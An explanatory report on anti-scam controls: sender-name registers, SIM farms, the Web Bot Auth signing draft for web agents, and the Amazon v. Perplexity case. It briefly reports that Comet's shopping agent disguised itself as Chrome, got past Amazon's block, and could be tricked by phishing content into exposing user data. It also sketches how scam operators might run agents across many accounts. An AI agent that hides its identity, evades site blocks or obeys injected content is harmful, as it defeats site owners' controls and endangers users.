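A business can send texts that show a name instead of a number. Unless someone checks the name, a scammer can send texts under a bank's name. Singapore opened a voluntary register of sender names in March 2022. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Relevance of ScamShield Mobile App*, the register works with SMS aggregators, which carry texts in bulk for businesses, to block messages that imitate a registered name.

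On 31 January 2023 Singapore made registration compulsory for every organisation that uses a sender name. The ministry planned to block all unregistered names after a six-month transition, but later official accounts describe a label instead. IMDA, the regulator of Singapore's phone companies, says texts from unregistered names carry the words "Likely-SCAM". The register had 198 members when the government announced the compulsory scheme in October 2022, and close to 4,000 by December 2023. Some of the new members had presumably already been texting under their own names, and their texts would have carried the scam label if they had registered late.

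Australia's sender register took effect on 1 July 2026. Under the rules described in a fact sheet from the Australian communications regulator (ACMA, 2025), phone companies must check that a sender has an Australian Business Number and a clear, legitimate reason to use the name, such as a matching business name or trademark. A second ACMA (2025) fact sheet explains that the same rule covers texts from overseas. It also counts marketing platforms and services that send login codes as telecommunications providers if they help to send texts.

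Australian phone companies label texts from unregistered names "Unverified", and phones group them in a single thread. ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026) says this gives lawful businesses time to register, and sets no final date. Courts can impose a penalty of up to A$250,000 for each contravention on a phone company that breaks the rules. The label is milder than Singapore's but less informative. ACMA's chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, said an unverified message could come from a scammer or from a legitimate business that has not registered. An unregistered clinic's appointment reminders may appear in the same thread as fake parcel notices. ACMA does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

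The US has no compulsory sender register. Instead, the industry vets business senders itself, which includes registering campaigns sent from ordinary ten-digit numbers. The FCC does require mobile companies to block texts that appear to come from a number on a do-not-originate list, much as voice providers must block calls. The FCC says the rule took effect on 3 September 2024, but the Congressional Research Service gives dates in 2023.

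As with calls, the rule does not stop a scammer who uses a working number, and there is no good before-and-after measurement of its effect. Robotexts, which are automated texts, rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023, before the FCC's rule took effect. In 2025 Americans reported losing more than $3.5 billion to impostor scams, and those scammers made contact most often by robotext. The rule has not stopped scammers from using texts, though the losses might have been larger without it.

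### Did Singapore's scams fall or move?

IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* reports that scams by text message in Singapore fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, while sender registration was still voluntary. Cases then fell by 70% in the three months after registration became compulsory.

The register is probably not the only cause of the decline. Phone companies also began scanning texts inside their networks in 2022 to find and block scams, and a comparison of single quarters depends on how bad the first one was. But the decline has lasted. Texts accounted for about 2,400 scam reports in 2021, or 10% of the total. In 2025 they accounted for 450, or about 1%, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*.

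Total scams rose at first. The Singapore Police Force (2023) counted 22,339 cases in the first half of 2023, up 64.5% from a year earlier, while text scams were collapsing. The annual total rose from 23,933 in 2021 to 51,501 in 2024.

Displacement may explain some of this rise, but there were too few text scams for it to explain much. Even if all 2,400 text scams of 2021 had moved to another channel, they would account for less than a tenth of the 27,568 additional cases in 2024. The true share could be higher, because text scams might have kept growing without the register, and some scammers who would have started with texts may have started elsewhere.

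The kinds of scam differ too. Trade publication Marketing-Interactive, citing the police, reported that cases involving Telegram rose by 137.5% in the first half of 2024. Of these, 38.6% were investment scams, 29.6% e-commerce scams and 25% job scams. Such scams usually depend on an advertisement or a long conversation, so a register of sender names was unlikely to stop them. The rise also came a year after registration became compulsory, which is later than expected if the register had pushed scammers onto Telegram.

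If scammers switched to another channel whenever one became harder to use, a fall in one row of the next table should come with a rise in another. The 2024 figures for each channel come from ScamShield's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025), and the rest from the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

| How the scammer made contact | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
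|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging apps | 8,358 | 4,731 | 4,636 |
| Social media | 7,726 | 5,883 | 4,488 |
| Phone calls | 2,763 | 3,206 | 1,631 |
| Online shopping sites | 2,922 | 1,857 | 1,890 |
| All scam cases | 26,563 | 19,644 | 16,821 |

Cases on messaging apps fell by 3,627 between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, while cases by phone rose by only 443. Increases across all the channels the police list offset less than half of that fall.

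The police attribute the fall in scam cases to codes of practice that Singapore issued in June 2024, which required Meta, Telegram, WeChat and the marketplace Carousell to act against scams. The timing fits, but the codes cannot fully explain the fall. Cases involving phone calls, which the codes do not cover, halved in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, while cases on messaging apps hardly changed. Total cases also remained well above the 13,576 of early 2022.

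### Fake couriers on iMessage

The evidence of displacement is better for a smaller group of scams, those that impersonate a known organisation in a short message. In the summer of 2026, Singaporeans received a wave of messages on iMessage, Apple's messaging service, about failed parcel deliveries. The senders posed as couriers such as Ninja Van and directed people to copies of the couriers' websites, where victims entered their card or bank details. A sender register is meant to prevent this kind of impersonation, but iMessages do not pass through it.

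AsiaOne's *Over $1.2m lost in courier phishing scams impersonating Ninja Van, J&T Express* (2026) cited police figures of at least 251 courier phishing cases between 24 June and 5 August. That is about six a day, nearly five times the daily average for all text-message scams in 2025. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Exploitation Of Apple Imessage By Scammers* (2026) reported that by 20 August estimated losses had reached S$2.2 million and police had disrupted more than 30,000 iMessage accounts since June.

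AsiaOne's *Apple iMessage courier phishing scams* (2026) says the messages usually came from numbers with foreign country codes, including Morocco's and the Philippines', or from email addresses made up of random characters. The senders therefore did not need a Singaporean number or a registered name. More than 270,000 Singaporean subscribers have asked their phone companies to block texts from overseas, but such a block would not stop iMessages, because they travel as internet data.

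No one has shown that the same people had previously sent fake courier texts, but the method had become difficult in the channel with a sender register and was thriving in a channel without one.

Singapore's government agencies send their texts under a single name, "gov.sg", and the police report that none of the 360 million messages sent so far was a scam. But registering the name with phone companies protected it only on those companies' networks, so in November 2025 Singapore directed Apple and Google to stop people from imitating "gov.sg" and agency names on the two companies' messaging services.

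On 17 August 2026 Singapore issued a new code of practice for messaging services that covers iMessage and Google Messages. AsiaOne's *Police warn of iMessage delivery phishing scams after victims lose over $31k* (2026) describes a mid-November police report that the courier scam had cost victims S$31,000 since 31 October. Estimated losses had risen by about S$1 million in a similar period in August. The drop is encouraging, but it is too early to attribute it to the code, because victims may report losses late and the police had also been closing accounts and warning the public.

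### What the phone company and the app company can see

Singapore's phone companies blocked around 40 million potential scam texts in 2025 and more than 11 million in the first half of 2026. They can scan ordinary texts because those cross their networks in readable form. Many messaging apps use end-to-end encryption, which scrambles each message so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. Phone companies carry these messages but can't filter them by their words or links.

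The company that runs the app cannot read messages in transit either, but it controls the accounts. Without breaking the encryption, it can see when an account was opened and how many strangers the account contacts, and it can learn what a message said if the recipient reports it. It can then close the account.

The app can also act on an encrypted message after it arrives, because the recipient's device has decrypted it by then. iMessage disables links in messages from unknown senders and flags the conversation as possible spam, though these protections did not stop the courier scams.

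Governments therefore have to work through companies such as Apple, Google and Meta. Their services are chokepoints, meaning that many operators depend on them and few companies supply them. Singapore's police can order these companies to remove scam accounts. The police say the companies have acted on every order, generally within 24 hours. Telegram used to ignore police requests but now complies. Singapore's government has proposed penalties of up to S$10 million for companies that disobey the codes or related directives.

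US law gives regulators less authority. The FCC's blocking rule for texts excludes both messaging apps and Rich Communication Services (RCS), a newer messaging system with similar features. An American carrier can therefore comply fully with the rule while its customers receive scams through these services.

### Genuine SIM cards in the wrong hands

Registers of sender names do not cover ordinary telephone numbers. 1Stream, which sells business communications services, tells its Australian customers that numeric senders fall outside the new rules. SIM farms can therefore send messages without being covered by these registers. They are banks of SIM cards run by machine so that bulk traffic looks like that of ordinary mobile users. To the network, the senders appear to be paying subscribers using their own numbers. A do-not-originate list does not help, because the numbers are in use.

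The supply of SIM cards depends on people willing to register them. Singapore has repeatedly tightened its registration requirements, but police say scammers still get local cards through shell companies and "mules", people who register a card and hand it over, usually for money. In 2025 the police disrupted more than 105,000 scam-related mobile lines, over twice as many as in 2024. One phone company, SIMBA, accounted for more than 39,300 of them. That year the police also worked with foreign police in a joint operation against six syndicates that hosted what the police call "Gateways and Simpools", equipment used by scammers who impersonate government officials.

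Since 28 February 2026, each person in Singapore may hold at most ten postpaid SIM cards across all phone companies. Registering as many lines as the police disrupted in 2025 would therefore take at least 10,500 people. Recruiting that many would be expensive and create many potential witnesses. The limit is less effective against shell companies, because it applies to individuals.

SIM cards also weaken controls on voice calls. A SIM box passes calls from the internet into the mobile network through ordinary SIM cards. In the US, a call from abroad would normally receive a C-level signature. If the same call comes out of a SIM box, the mobile company sees its own subscriber using a number that it assigned, and can sign the call at A-level. The signature is accurate for the SIM card's account but contains no information about the person abroad. A traceback would lead to the mobile company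 and from there to whoever registered the card, who may be a mule.

Singapore's experience suggests that blocking spoofed calls makes local SIM cards more valuable. In December 2022 its phone companies began blocking calls from abroad that displayed Singaporean numbers. IMDA counted about 700 million international calls with the country's +65 prefix in the first nine months of 2022, and 18 million in the same months of 2023. Scammers abroad then needed a real local number to display one. Impersonation of government officials, mostly by phone and WhatsApp, rose from 1,504 cases in 2024 to 3,363 in 2025.

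The link is plausible but unproven. After rising, cases of this kind fell in the first half of 2026, as did phone scams in general. The ten-card limit and the police raids may have helped, and the notifications that major banks now show in their apps when they really are calling a customer may have too.

False base stations are portable transmitters that imitate a mobile mast, so that nearby phones connect to them and receive texts without going through the phone company. The texts bypass both the aggregator that checks sender names and the network filter that looks for scams, and the phone company has no record of them to trace. Someone has to bring the transmitter close to the victims, so an AI agent could write the messages but would still need a person to move the equipment.

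### What a texting agent needs

Suppose the heating company's agent sends inspection reminders by text to customers in Australia. The company has a business number and a name that matches it, so its phone company can register the name. The register makes the heating company easy to contact if something goes wrong. But registration, like an A-level signature, does not check the message itself, and a registered name may make a false gas-leak warning more convincing.

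When customers send texts through a platform, the register mainly helps prevent impersonation. A platform that sends texts for thousands of agents would have to check that each customer has a reason to use its chosen name, so a fraudster could not have an agent text under the name of a well-known bank. The fraudster could still register an unremarkable business and use that business's real name.

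A hidden operator can avoid the name check by texting from ordinary numbers, but then loses the trust that a familiar name brings. Distributed operators may never encounter a register. If 5,000 people each run a copy of an agent from their own phone, every copy uses a genuine SIM card in its owner's name, and nobody comes near a limit of ten cards. Each phone might also send too few messages to look suspicious.

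An agent needs an account to use a messaging app, and opening one usually takes a phone number or an email address. Since January 2025, Singapore's law has covered the misuse of local SIM cards to set up messaging accounts, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025). The iMessage campaign shows that this law achieves little when a service accepts foreign numbers and email addresses.

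Keeping an account is harder than opening one, because recipients report scams and the app company closes accounts. As with expelled telephone companies, scammers still profit if an account earns more than it costs before it closes. The iMessage losses of S$2.2 million come to about S$73 for each of the 30,000 accounts that police disrupted. This is only a rough guide to income, since scammers do not keep everything their victims lose and police will have missed some accounts. But if a new account costs a few dollars, scammers may profit even when accounts are closed very quickly. Removing an account within a day is far quicker than the 183 days the FCC spent on Belthrough, but an account is far cheaper to replace than a telephone company.

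Checks on new accounts also don't stop scammers from using stolen ones. In the first half of 2026, Singapore's police recorded 391 cases in which scammers took over someone's WhatsApp account and asked that person's contacts for money. These accounts had real owners and normal histories, and the recipients knew the names. New rules will require designated services to get stronger consent from the account holder before allowing a login from an unfamiliar device.

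The police do not attribute the iMessage campaign to AI agents, and sending thousands of identical parcel notices does not require an agent. Agents would be more useful in scams that depend on conversation. In 80.8% of Singapore's cases in the first half of 2026, victims made the transfers themselves, usually after a scammer had persuaded them. The police describe WhatsApp groups in which one scammer plays an investment mentor and others play satisfied members. A single operator could use agents to play all these roles in many groups at once.

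That would remove much of the labour from the scam, but every part would still need an account. Limits on how quickly a new account can contact strangers or join groups would therefore restrain such an operator more than a register of names would. They would also inconvenience new users who have just moved to the country or lost a phone, and would do little against thousands of people who each lent an agent their existing account.

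## Signed requests from web agents

Unlike messaging apps, most public web pages don't require an account, so an agent needs only an internet connection to read them. The website receives the internet address that sent the request and a few lines of text with the program's description of itself. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, lets automated programs sign their requests, much as telephone companies sign caller ID. OpenAI, Google and Amazon sign some of their agents' requests, but no rule requires this.

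### Names, addresses and robots.txt

A web program normally gives its name in a line called the User-Agent. OpenAI tells website owners that its search crawler, a program that collects pages for search results, uses the name OAI-SearchBot. Nothing ties that name to OpenAI, so any program can send it.

Even an honest agent may send an uninformative name. Many agents operate a real browser and give the browser's name so that pages display properly. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison inspected a request from ChatGPT's agent and found that the agent identified itself as Chrome. Only a separate signature linked the request to ChatGPT. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity also concerns an agent that looked like ordinary Chrome.

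Companies publish lists of the internet addresses their bots use, so a website can check whether a bot that identifies itself as OAI-SearchBot comes from one of OpenAI's addresses. These lists go out of date, and they work badly for agents that run on rented cloud computers. Gaddamanugu, writing on Amazon's security blog, notes that thousands of separate programs can share the same cloud addresses. A site that allows those addresses for one good agent also admits the other programs that use them. An operator who wants to avoid recognition can use a residential proxy, which sends the agent's traffic through home internet connections.

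A website can also post a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that particular programs should not visit. The file is only a request, and a program's operator can ignore it or run the program under another name. Large companies also disagree about whether it applies to agents acting for a user. According to the trade publication Search Engine Journal, OpenAI and Anthropic follow robots.txt when a user asks their assistants to open a page, but Google's equivalent, Google-Agent, does not.

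### How an agent signs a request

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version of Web Bot Auth. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for their owners, and Major works for Google.

The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a key directory, a file at a fixed location on its website. The agent then adds three lines to each request. Signature-Agent gives the web address of the directory's site. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the signature's creation and expiry times, and a fingerprint of the key. The third line is the signature.

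Suppose the heating company runs an agent that checks the price of furnace filters on a supplier's website. A simplified version of its request looks like this:

```
GET /furnace-filters
Host: parts.example
Signature-Agent: heating.example
Signature-Input: covers Host, GET, /furnace-filters, Signature-Agent
                 created 10:00, expires 10:05
                 key K7, tag web-bot-auth
Signature: q9XbT4...
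```

The supplier's server checks it in four steps:

1. It fetches the key directory from heating.example, unless it already has a recent copy.
2. It looks for key K7 in the directory.
3. It confirms that the signature has not expired.
4. It uses the public key to check the signature against the parts of the request that Signature-Input lists.

If all four steps succeed, the supplier knows that someone holding a key published at heating.example signed the request. A scraper could write "heating.example" in its own request, but it could not produce a signature that matches a key in the heating company's directory.

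Anyone who obtains a copy of the signed request can resend it before 10:05, and it will still pass. To prevent this, the agent can include a number that it uses only once, and the supplier can refuse any number it has already seen. The protocol requires neither step. Meunier and Major recommend only that signatures last no more than 24 hours. The signature Willison found was valid for an hour.

The signed parts also limit what a copier can do. In the example, changing the page from /furnace-filters to /checkout would make the check fail. But the protocol requires the agent to sign only the website's name and the Signature-Agent line. A copier could then request any page on the supplier's site, or submit any form, until the signature expired. The signature protects a form's contents only if the agent adds a digest, a short code computed from those contents, and signs that too.

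Sometimes the supplier cannot complete the check, perhaps because heating.example is offline. Meunier and Major advise treating such a request as "unverified" rather than invalid, and judging it by the site's usual methods.

Anyone who steals the private key can sign requests as the heating company. The company's only remedy is to remove the key from its directory. The protocol has no way to alert websites to the removal, so they may keep using their saved copies until those expire, which takes a day in the draft's example.

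### The agent card

A key directory contains only keys. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a second file, the Signature Agent Card, in which the operator describes the agent. It can include:

- a name, a contact address and a page explaining what the agent does
- whether a user triggers its visits or it crawls on its own
- what the operator will do with the content, such as mining it for data
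- how many requests per second to expect, and how a website can slow the agent down
- which robots.txt instructions it follows

A website overloaded by an agent's requests would then know whom to contact. It could also compare the agent's stated request rate with its actual rate, as the National Consumer Law Center wants telephone providers to do with their customers' calls. If the heating company's card listed a rate of one request a second and the agent sent 500, the supplier would have good reason to block it.

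The operator writes the card, and the proposal does not require anyone to check it. Nearly every field is optional, so a card with only a name would be valid. According to the proposal, malicious operators may list properties that are not theirs. Signatures can show who published a card, but not whether its stated purpose is true.

The proposal also describes registries, which are lists of links to agents' cards. Anyone could publish a registry, and a website could choose which to trust. The card was still its three authors' proposal, not a working-group document, when Meunier and Major cited it in September.

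### Who signs and who checks

The IETF set up its Web Bot Auth working group in October 2025. The IETF slide deck *WebBotAuth Charter* reports that the group's first meeting showed no clear view of the scope. The charter itself, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, called for a finished specification by April 2026, but the group's first official draft is dated 1 September and is not yet a standard.

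OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that ChatGPT's cloud browser already signs its requests, and that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel check the signatures automatically. These four companies host, deliver or protect other people's websites, so a site that uses one of them does not need to write its own checking software. At launch, the browser could not sign in to websites or make payments, which limited the harm it could do.

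Google is more cautious. According to its *Changelog*, it added Google-Agent to its public list of programs that visit websites on 20 March 2026, and added instructions for checking the agent's signatures on 4 May. *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that only some Google-Agent requests are signed. Google advises websites to keep using address checks and User-Agent names. It also suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can send the page first, check the signature afterwards and penalise the agent's later requests if the check fails.

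Amazon offers both request signing and signature checking. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) announced signing for a cloud browser that Amazon's customers use to run their agents. The signing is meant to reduce CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. A month later, AWS (2025) added signature checks to its web firewall, but only for sites that use Amazon's content delivery network.

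Cloudflare's *The age of agents* names Browserbase, which supplies browsers to AI companies, and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block, as partners in its signed-agent programme. The bot-protection company DataDome also accepts signatures, according to its *Web Bot Auth*. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* (2026), a summary of adoption in August, says signing is in production at several organisations but still "niche on the open web".

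None of these companies appears to have published the share of web requests that are signed. The closest figures are for bots in general. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) uses Cloudflare data to put bots at 35.5% of web requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, who work at Cloudflare, write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. They do not define traffic, and may be counting something other than requests.

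Cloudflare also divides requests from "verified" bots by company. Meta sent 17.1% of them in the third quarter, and Anthropic sent 7.3% in September. "Verified" means that Cloudflare has approved the bot. A bot can be approved without signing its requests, so these shares do not measure the use of Web Bot Auth either.

### Compared with signed caller ID

Both systems use the same kind of cryptography, but the institutions around them are very different.

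| | Signed caller ID in the US | Web Bot Auth |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | A telephone company | The agent's operator, or a platform that runs the agent |
| Who confirms whose key it is | One of 11 certification authorities | The signer, on its own website |
| Who may sign | Companies that meet the Governance Authority's conditions | Anyone who can publish a web page |
| What the signer states about its customer | An A-, B- or C-level | Nothing |
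| Who can expel a signer | The Governance Authority, often after FCC action | Nobody, though any website can block one |
| Duty to help trace abuse | An answer within 24 hours | None |
| Traffic without a signature | The first intermediate provider to receive an unsigned internet-based call must sign it | Arrives unsigned, and each website decides what to do |

Web Bot Auth avoids the worst failure of signed caller ID, the false A-level attestation, because signers make claims only about themselves. The signature also travels in ordinary request headers, so the web has no equivalent of the old telephone links that drop signatures. However, some intermediate servers may remove these headers, and OpenAI tells website owners to check for this if their sites block its browser.

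This simplicity means that the signature contains less information. When ChatGPT's browser visits an online shop, the shop can confirm that the request came from OpenAI's service but not which user sent it. The working group's charter excludes identifying the end user. Like an originating telephone provider, OpenAI has the customer's account and can close it. But no rule like the telephone companies' 24-hour deadline requires OpenAI to look up the account or reply if the shop complains about a visit.

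An agent may also reach a website through another company's browser. Meunier and Major allow the agent's operator and the browser company to sign the same request, so that the website can check that the browser company forwarded something the operator had signed. This could partly close the web equivalent of what the FCC calls the "knowledge gap", where resellers stand between a telephone company and the real caller. But the second signature does not prove that the operator authorised the browser company to act for it, and nothing requires an operator further back to sign.

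A signer with a bad reputation can start again more easily than a telephone company can. Meunier and Major write that "[n]othing stops an Agent from abandoning a URL" and setting up another. They designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them across visits. Those operators have a reason to protect a long record under one web address, but for anyone else the address is as disposable as Belthrough's company name, and probably much cheaper to replace.

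Websites also have no shared procedure for reporting a bad signer. The charter rules out tracking or assigning reputations, and the protocol gives sites no way to warn each other. If the heating company's agent damaged 50 suppliers' sites, each supplier would have to discover the problem on its own, unless a company such as Cloudflare served many of them and noticed the pattern.

### Valid signatures on unwanted requests

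Meunier and Major write that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent, whether the Agent is benign", or whether it has permission. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) gives some examples. A correctly signed agent could copy a shop's entire catalogue at a rate the shop never accepted. Someone could steal the agent's key, or the company behind it could behave well for six months and then change its business.

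Prosopo sells bot detection, so it benefits if websites believe signatures are not enough. But its examples follow from the protocol, and they are a problem for any website that treats a valid signature as permission. Amazon's firewall now lets verified AI agents through by default, where it used to block AI bots it could not verify. Vercel requires no extra setup to admit ChatGPT's browser. A website owner who never changes these settings has in effect let the hosting company decide which signers to trust. Anyone who stole a trusted signer's key would also get through, until the website stopped accepting the key or noticed the thief's behaviour.

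Prosopo expects large, reputable companies that lose customers when websites block them to sign their agents' requests. It expects ticket scalpers to keep using real browsers and residential proxies instead, so that their programs look like people. If so, a website would need an identity-based policy for signed agents and a behaviour-based one for everything else.

This matches the pattern among the four kinds of operator. An identified company gains most from signing. A platform customer's requests carry the platform's signature, so the website can block the whole platform or complain to it, but usually cannot single out the customer. A hidden operator can leave its requests unsigned.

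Signing requests is difficult for agents that run on each user's own computer, such as Block's Goose, even when the operators are honest. If every copy of Goose contained the same private key, any user might extract it and sign unrelated traffic as Goose. If each user had a separate key pair, each would need somewhere to publish the public key, and a website would see thousands of unfamiliar signers. Meunier and Major advise against sharing one key across unrelated agents and warn that a key tied to one person could be used to track that person.

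### People blocked as bots

Unsigned traffic also includes requests from nearly everyone who browses the web in person, and the working group does not expect that to change. Nottingham's *Web Bot Auth Background and Context*, a presentation to the group, lists as one constraint that ordinary browsers must keep working as they are. Meunier and Major add that a website cannot tell from a missing signature whether the visitor is a person or a program.

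Websites still have to guess which visitors are bots, and they often guess wrong about people who protect their privacy. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) describes visitors who meet registration walls, block pages and repeated CAPTCHAs when they open a news site in a private window, shop through a VPN (a service that hides their internet address) or turn on defences against tracking. These privacy tools remove the details that websites use to recognise returning customers, so a careful person can look much like a bot.

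Mozilla, whose Firefox browser competes partly on privacy, gives no error rate, and the companies that filter web traffic do not appear to publish one either. A rough calculation suggests that even a good filter could affect many people. In a million requests with the bot share that TechnologyChecker reports, 645,000 would come from people. A filter that wrongly stopped 2% of those would block 12,900 legitimate requests. If it also caught 90% of the bots' requests, these mistakes would be about 4% of everything it stopped, which the website's owner might consider a success. But someone who always uses a VPN could run into such mistakes every day.

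Signing by bots could help these visitors if it left filters with fewer doubtful requests to sort. It could also hurt them, because website operators may be more willing to block all unsigned requests once good agents have a way to identify themselves. Mozilla wants people to have a separate way to get through. Its *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* announced an initiative with other browser makers and Cloudflare to control abusive bots while keeping the web "anonymous by default". Mozilla acknowledges that its proposed design still has problems to solve.

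### Who decides which agents may browse

The WebBotAuthN Working Group's *DRAFT Charter* said the design "should not introduce any new 'choke points'" around the identity of automated visitors. The approved charter is weaker on this point. It says the group will consider the burden that new methods place on bots and websites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks".

Critics worry mainly about delivery networks, companies that deliver web pages to visitors and filter out unwanted traffic. Cloudflare is the most prominent. Weiss and colleagues say that more than 20% of the web, and 36% of the most-visited sites, sit behind its network. In mid-2025 it began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new customers' sites. Cloudflare "manually approves" the services on its list of verified bots, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide*. It also employs one of the protocol's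 two authors and is developing a service that lets websites charge agents for access.

EFF, a US digital-rights group, argued in June 2026 that signed identities would make it easier for websites to block anyone they chose, including competitors and dissidents. It said a site could admit only approved bots and demand payment from the rest, which would shut out researchers, archivists, start-ups and accessibility tools for disabled people. Sarah McKenna, whose company Sequentum collects web data, made a related argument to the working group in November 2025. *Mission Critical Web Data* (McKenna, 2025) warns that influence could become concentrated in a few hands if only some organisations can gather public information.

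Other critics object more to Cloudflare's use of the protocol than to the protocol itself. Nemethi, in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, calls request signing the right long-term approach, but complains that Cloudflare's version lets the company both judge agents and control their access. The journalist Mathew Ingram, in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, describes Cloudflare's signed-agent programme as an index of crawlers and agents that the company itself will approve.

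Defenders reply that websites already block automated visitors without distinguishing between them. Cloudflare argued in April 2026 that website operators usually cannot tell whether a request will show a page to one person or feed it into a large automated system. AWS says that firewalls treat all automated traffic as suspicious, so agents often need a person to finish their tasks. Signing helps agents that such filters would otherwise block. The change to Amazon's firewall, for example, opened sites to signed agents that the same filter would previously have stopped.

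The protocol does not require a gatekeeper either. An agent can sign without registering anywhere, and any website can check the signature without help from a delivery network. But to do so, the website has to fetch a file from an address that a stranger supplied, and Meunier and Major list several precautions against harmful addresses. Most small sites will probably leave this work to Cloudflare or a competitor and accept its default settings. The critics are therefore right that power is likely to end up with the delivery networks, although much of it comes from their existing size and would remain without Web Bot Auth.

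This chokepoint could let Cloudflare shut a harmful agent out of a large part of the web at once, but only while Cloudflare can recognise the agent. An operator who loses approval can stop signing requests and disguise the agent as ordinary Chrome, perhaps through a residential proxy. An archive or university that insists on identifying itself honestly cannot do that, so a refusal would keep it out.

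In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a different system, which would let a website separate wanted bots from unwanted ones and limit how many requests they make, without linking a request to a particular sender. A website could then control the load on its servers without recording which archive or newspaper had visited. But the system would lose most of a signature's usefulness after something goes wrong, because an investigator could not find the agent's operator from the request alone.

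## Amazon v. Perplexity

Signing requests helps a website only when an agent's maker wants the site to recognise the agent. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in agent that can shop on Amazon. Perplexity declined to label the agent's visits, but Amazon identified the agent as Perplexity's anyway and sued in November 2025. No court order keeping the agent out appears to have taken effect in the 13 months since.

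### Shopping inside the customer's account

Comet runs on the user's own computer, like any other browser. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes how Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, works. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find a furnace filter. It takes a screenshot of the Amazon page in the browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back an instruction, perhaps to click on a search result, and the Assistant carries it out. The browser then requests the next page from Amazon, and the cycle repeats.

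Amazon therefore receives requests from the customer's browser and internet connection, while the customer is signed in. Comet doesn't need a residential proxy to look like a household customer, because it runs on the customer's computer.

The browser's User-Agent line could still have identified the agent, but Amazon alleges that Comet sent the same line as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, reports that Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent line that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. A Web Bot Auth signature would have identified the agent more reliably, but Perplexity had the same reason not to send one.

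### What Amazon demanded

The two companies had already quarrelled over an earlier product. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon to Perplexity's chief executive, Kaba (2025) says that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few of its own Amazon accounts. Customers therefore risked having trouble with returns. According to Amazon, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies agreed on terms.

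Comet's agent used each customer's own account instead. Amazon noticed the agent in early August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. When Perplexity refused, Amazon put up a technical block. The letter says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got past the block.

In its letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon demanded that the agent identify itself and that Perplexity respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do in its store. Amazon also said publicly that it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to remove Amazon from Comet altogether. Perplexity therefore had good reason to expect that Amazon would block the agent as soon as it identified itself.

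Kaba gives security and the quality of the shopping as reasons for the demands. Researchers had reported that phishing messages and malicious links could trick Comet's agent into exposing a user's data. The agent also might not choose the best price or delivery method, and it did not offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way.

### The hacking claim

Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in San Francisco on 4 November, as Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against unauthorised access to computers, and California's equivalent.

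The customer had let the Assistant into the account, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out, so the trial court had to decide whose permission counted. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. Chesney followed a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had blocked it and sent a cease-and-desist letter. The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit* explains that, under that precedent, continued access may be illegal even if the users consent.

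The order was due to take effect on 17 March. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, paused it before that date, according to Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one way to see the case was that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, Stockopedia reported. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

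On 4 August 2026 the judges set aside the injunction because they found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not need to decide the question of permission. Perplexity's servers exchanged data with the Assistant, and only the user's browser contacted Amazon. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the law applies to people and companies, and the court considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court's reasoning therefore meant that the user had accessed Amazon.

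The judges were also wary of Amazon's reading of the law because the same law carries criminal penalties, so customers who used the Assistant might have been committing a crime by helping Perplexity gain access. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 10 September the court rejected another request from Amazon.

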